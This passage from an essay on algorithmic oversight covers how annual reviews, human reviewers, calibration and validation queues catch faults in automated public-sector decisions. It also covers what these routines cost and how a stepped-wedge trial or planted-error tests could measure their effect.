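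Any organisation could use the Comptroller's method to test whether its annual review finds faults. The benefit agency could give last year's review material to people who did not work on it, without telling them the conclusions, and compare the problems they find with those the review found.

A careful check can still miss a fault if it measures the wrong thing. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of the people hired. If everyone else was a man, women's hiring rate was about 93% of men's, so a New York-style audit would not have flagged a problem. The researchers found five disparities when they followed candidates through the whole process. The shortlisting ratio was 0.79 for jobs with mid-level salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs, and women and men had different salaries within 15 of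 20 sectors. Staff can use such disparities to choose which files to read, though a disparity doesn't prove that any particular decision was wrong.

Annual review can work much better than this. The experts who checked typed test answers each year in Texas could see the answers as well as summary rates, and the state could correct the marks. The routine clearly improved decisions for the students who gained credit, but that doesn't show that it reduced the error rate in the next year's tests.

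### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green thinks many oversight rules do harm. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. If so, the rules make flawed systems seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the systems' operators. An agency can answer criticism of its model by pointing out that a human makes the final decision.

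Workload is part of the problem. Green said in a newspaper comment that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A benefit reviewer with four minutes per file would sign 120 decisions in an eight-hour day. If one of those decisions turns out to rest on a misread rent agreement, the record will show the reviewer's name. Unless it also shows that day's caseload, nobody will see that a manager had left too little time for a proper check.

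Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, make a similar argument about AI agents. They warn that the people supervising agents can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no practical way to prevent. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. They argue that supervisors need to understand the system, see what it is doing and be able to direct it before they can step in usefully.

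An example from a biology laboratory supports both the critics and the defenders of human review. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the accepted range. Anyone who checked only the answer would have passed it. The researchers caught the mistake because they had the expertise and time to examine how the agent reached its result.

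Reviewers in public agencies can also catch errors when they have enough time and training. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes, and considers it an open question how much oversight can improve. Trials of training have shown clear gains in some tasks and none in others. Testing particular reviewers on a particular task is therefore more useful than making general claims about whether people can oversee algorithms.

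Such tests would fit within Green's remedy. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be suitable evidence at the first stage.

The remaining disagreement is over what to do when the result is poor. If reviewers catch only 20 of 100 planted errors, an agency that has already bought the model will want to retrain them and test again, which is reasonable once or twice. If the catch rate stays at 20% and the agency keeps using the model anyway, its reviewers give a faulty system the appearance of human control, as Green fears. An organisation should therefore decide before the test what result would make it stop using the model for those cases.

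### What the routines cost

Official estimates cover only a small part of the cost. The ICO estimates that reading its new guidance once takes a manager 3 hours and 10 minutes and costs £111. It calls this a lower bound because several teams in a large organisation will need to read the guidance. One reading at each of the estimated 44,000 British businesses that use automated decision-making would cost about £4.9 million. The assessment also includes savings of £4.7 million a year on legal advice, but a footnote attributes these to the 2025 legislation, not the guidance. It lists supplier checks, fairness testing and record keeping as continuing costs without giving amounts, and has no figure for reviewers' hours.

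The benefit agency's costs give a rough idea of what is missing. The table uses the earlier examples and assumes a wage of $30 an hour for everyone and two material model changes a year. It leaves out the reviewers' ordinary work on claims.

| Routine | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing 300 random decisions a month, an hour each | 3,600 | $108,000 |
| Calibration rounds for twenty reviewers, every three months | 213 | $6,400 |
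| Recoding 800 overrides and teaching new categories | 147 | $4,400 |
| Reading 250 files and retraining reviewers for each of two model changes | 660 | $19,800 |
| Total | 4,620 | $138,600 |

If each wrong decision costs $200, the routines pay for themselves by preventing about 690 a year. A fault that adds 100 wrong decisions a month would produce that many in about seven months, so finding one such fault seven months earlier would be enough. Cutting the audits would save more than three quarters of the total cost, but the agency could then not tell whether the other $30,600 was doing any good.

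Checking how a system reached its answer can take much longer than checking the answer. Passi and Singh describe a group of five AI agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words. At 75 words a minute, the reading speed the ICO assumes for its guidance, a reviewer would need more than an hour and a half to read the log.

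### Fixed cycles and the validation queue

The OCC complained that fixed review cycles waste effort on low-risk models. A routine check of a safe model can also delay an urgent improvement to another.

Suppose a validation team takes two weeks on average over each job and receives 20 jobs in a 50-week year. It is busy 80% of the time. If jobs arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before work begins:

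wait = average job length × *u*/(1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of time the team is busy. Here the wait is 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8 weeks. If five of the jobs are full reviews of low-risk models and the team drops them, *u* falls to 0.6 and the wait to three weeks. For a change that would prevent 50 wrong decisions a month, those five weeks are worth about $11,500.

The argument for making scheduled reviews compulsory is that a team that puts urgent changes first and leaves reviews for quiet periods may have no quiet periods in a busy year. The department waiting for a new model complains if it is late, but hardly anyone complains when the review of a model that seems to work is postponed. The ICO's assessment adds an economic reason, which is that when an automated decision goes wrong, the person affected often bears the loss instead of the organisation. An organisation that considers only its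 own losses will therefore review too little.

The field evidence gives this argument some support. Few of the British employers regularly reviewed their results for bias when doing so was voluntary. New York's experience suggests that a legal duty changes little if employers decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks the contents of the audit.

A short fixed check would address much of the complaint. If the validation team spent one day on each of the five low-risk models, looking for changes in data, use or results, the work would take one week a year instead of ten. The average wait would stay close to three weeks, and somebody would still have to look at each model on a set date.

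### How to measure whether decisions improve

Comparing errors before and after a new routine starts can mislead. If the agency starts calibration in January and its supplier releases a better model in March, errors will probably fall whether or not calibration helped. Comparing offices that chose calibration with offices that didn't can also mislead, because the first group may already have had more careful managers.

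A large benefit service could avoid both problems by introducing calibration in its offices at different times, in random order. For example, a quarter of the offices could start in each of April, July, October and January. In August, only half of the offices would have calibration, but all of them would have the same law and the same model. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Every office eventually gets the routine, which makes the study easier to justify to staff and claimants.

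Each month, auditors would re-decide a random sample of claims from every office, using the evidence. They must not know which offices have started calibration or what the first reviewer decided. They also should not see the reviewer's notes, because calibration may teach people to write more convincing reasons without improving their decisions. The auditors should not join the calibration rounds either. Otherwise, reviewers might agree with them more often simply because both groups had learned the same mistaken rule.

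The sample for testing calibration should be drawn from claims that reviewers decided, since calibration can't directly affect the automatic decisions. If calibration would cut the share of reviewers' decisions that are wrong from 6% to 4%, auditors would need about 1,860 files from each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes an ordinary comparison of the two groups and that every file is independent.

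Files from the same office are not fully independent, because they share managers, reviewers and local landlords. If 1% of the variation in errors comes from differences between offices, *m* files from one office provide only as much information as

*m* / (1 + 0.01 × (*m* − 1))

independent files. This number can never exceed 100, however many files the auditors read. With 12 offices in each group, the study could therefore never reach the equivalent of 1,860. With 30 in each group, about 160 files per office would be enough, or 9,700 in all. At an hour each, these would cost about $290,000, less than $5,000 an office. A staggered start can manage with fewer offices, because it also compares each office with its own earlier results, which removes lasting differences between them.

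None of the field studies above used such a design. The ICO did not examine outcomes. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know whether New York's law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The experiments on GRE essay raters come closer because they measured accuracy after calibration, but they covered days of essay scoring rather than months of decisions about people's money. American states already check unemployment benefits at random, so they have much of the data that a trial of calibration would need.

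Annual review is harder to test because it can help only when there is a fault to find. An organisation with many automated systems could assign each system's review to a random month. Halfway through the year, it would compare error rates in the systems already reviewed with error rates in those still awaiting review, using samples that include automatic decisions. If staff learned of a serious fault in a system awaiting review, they would repair it at once and record when and how they found it.

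With one fault a year in each system, such a study might take several years. A quicker test would use copies of the benefit system that handle no real claims, and put known faults into some of them. One might have last year's savings limit, another a threshold that no longer matches the scores, and a third no fault. Several teams would carry out their normal annual review of each copy. The organisation would learn within weeks which faults they found, how many hours they spent and how often they reported a fault that wasn't there.
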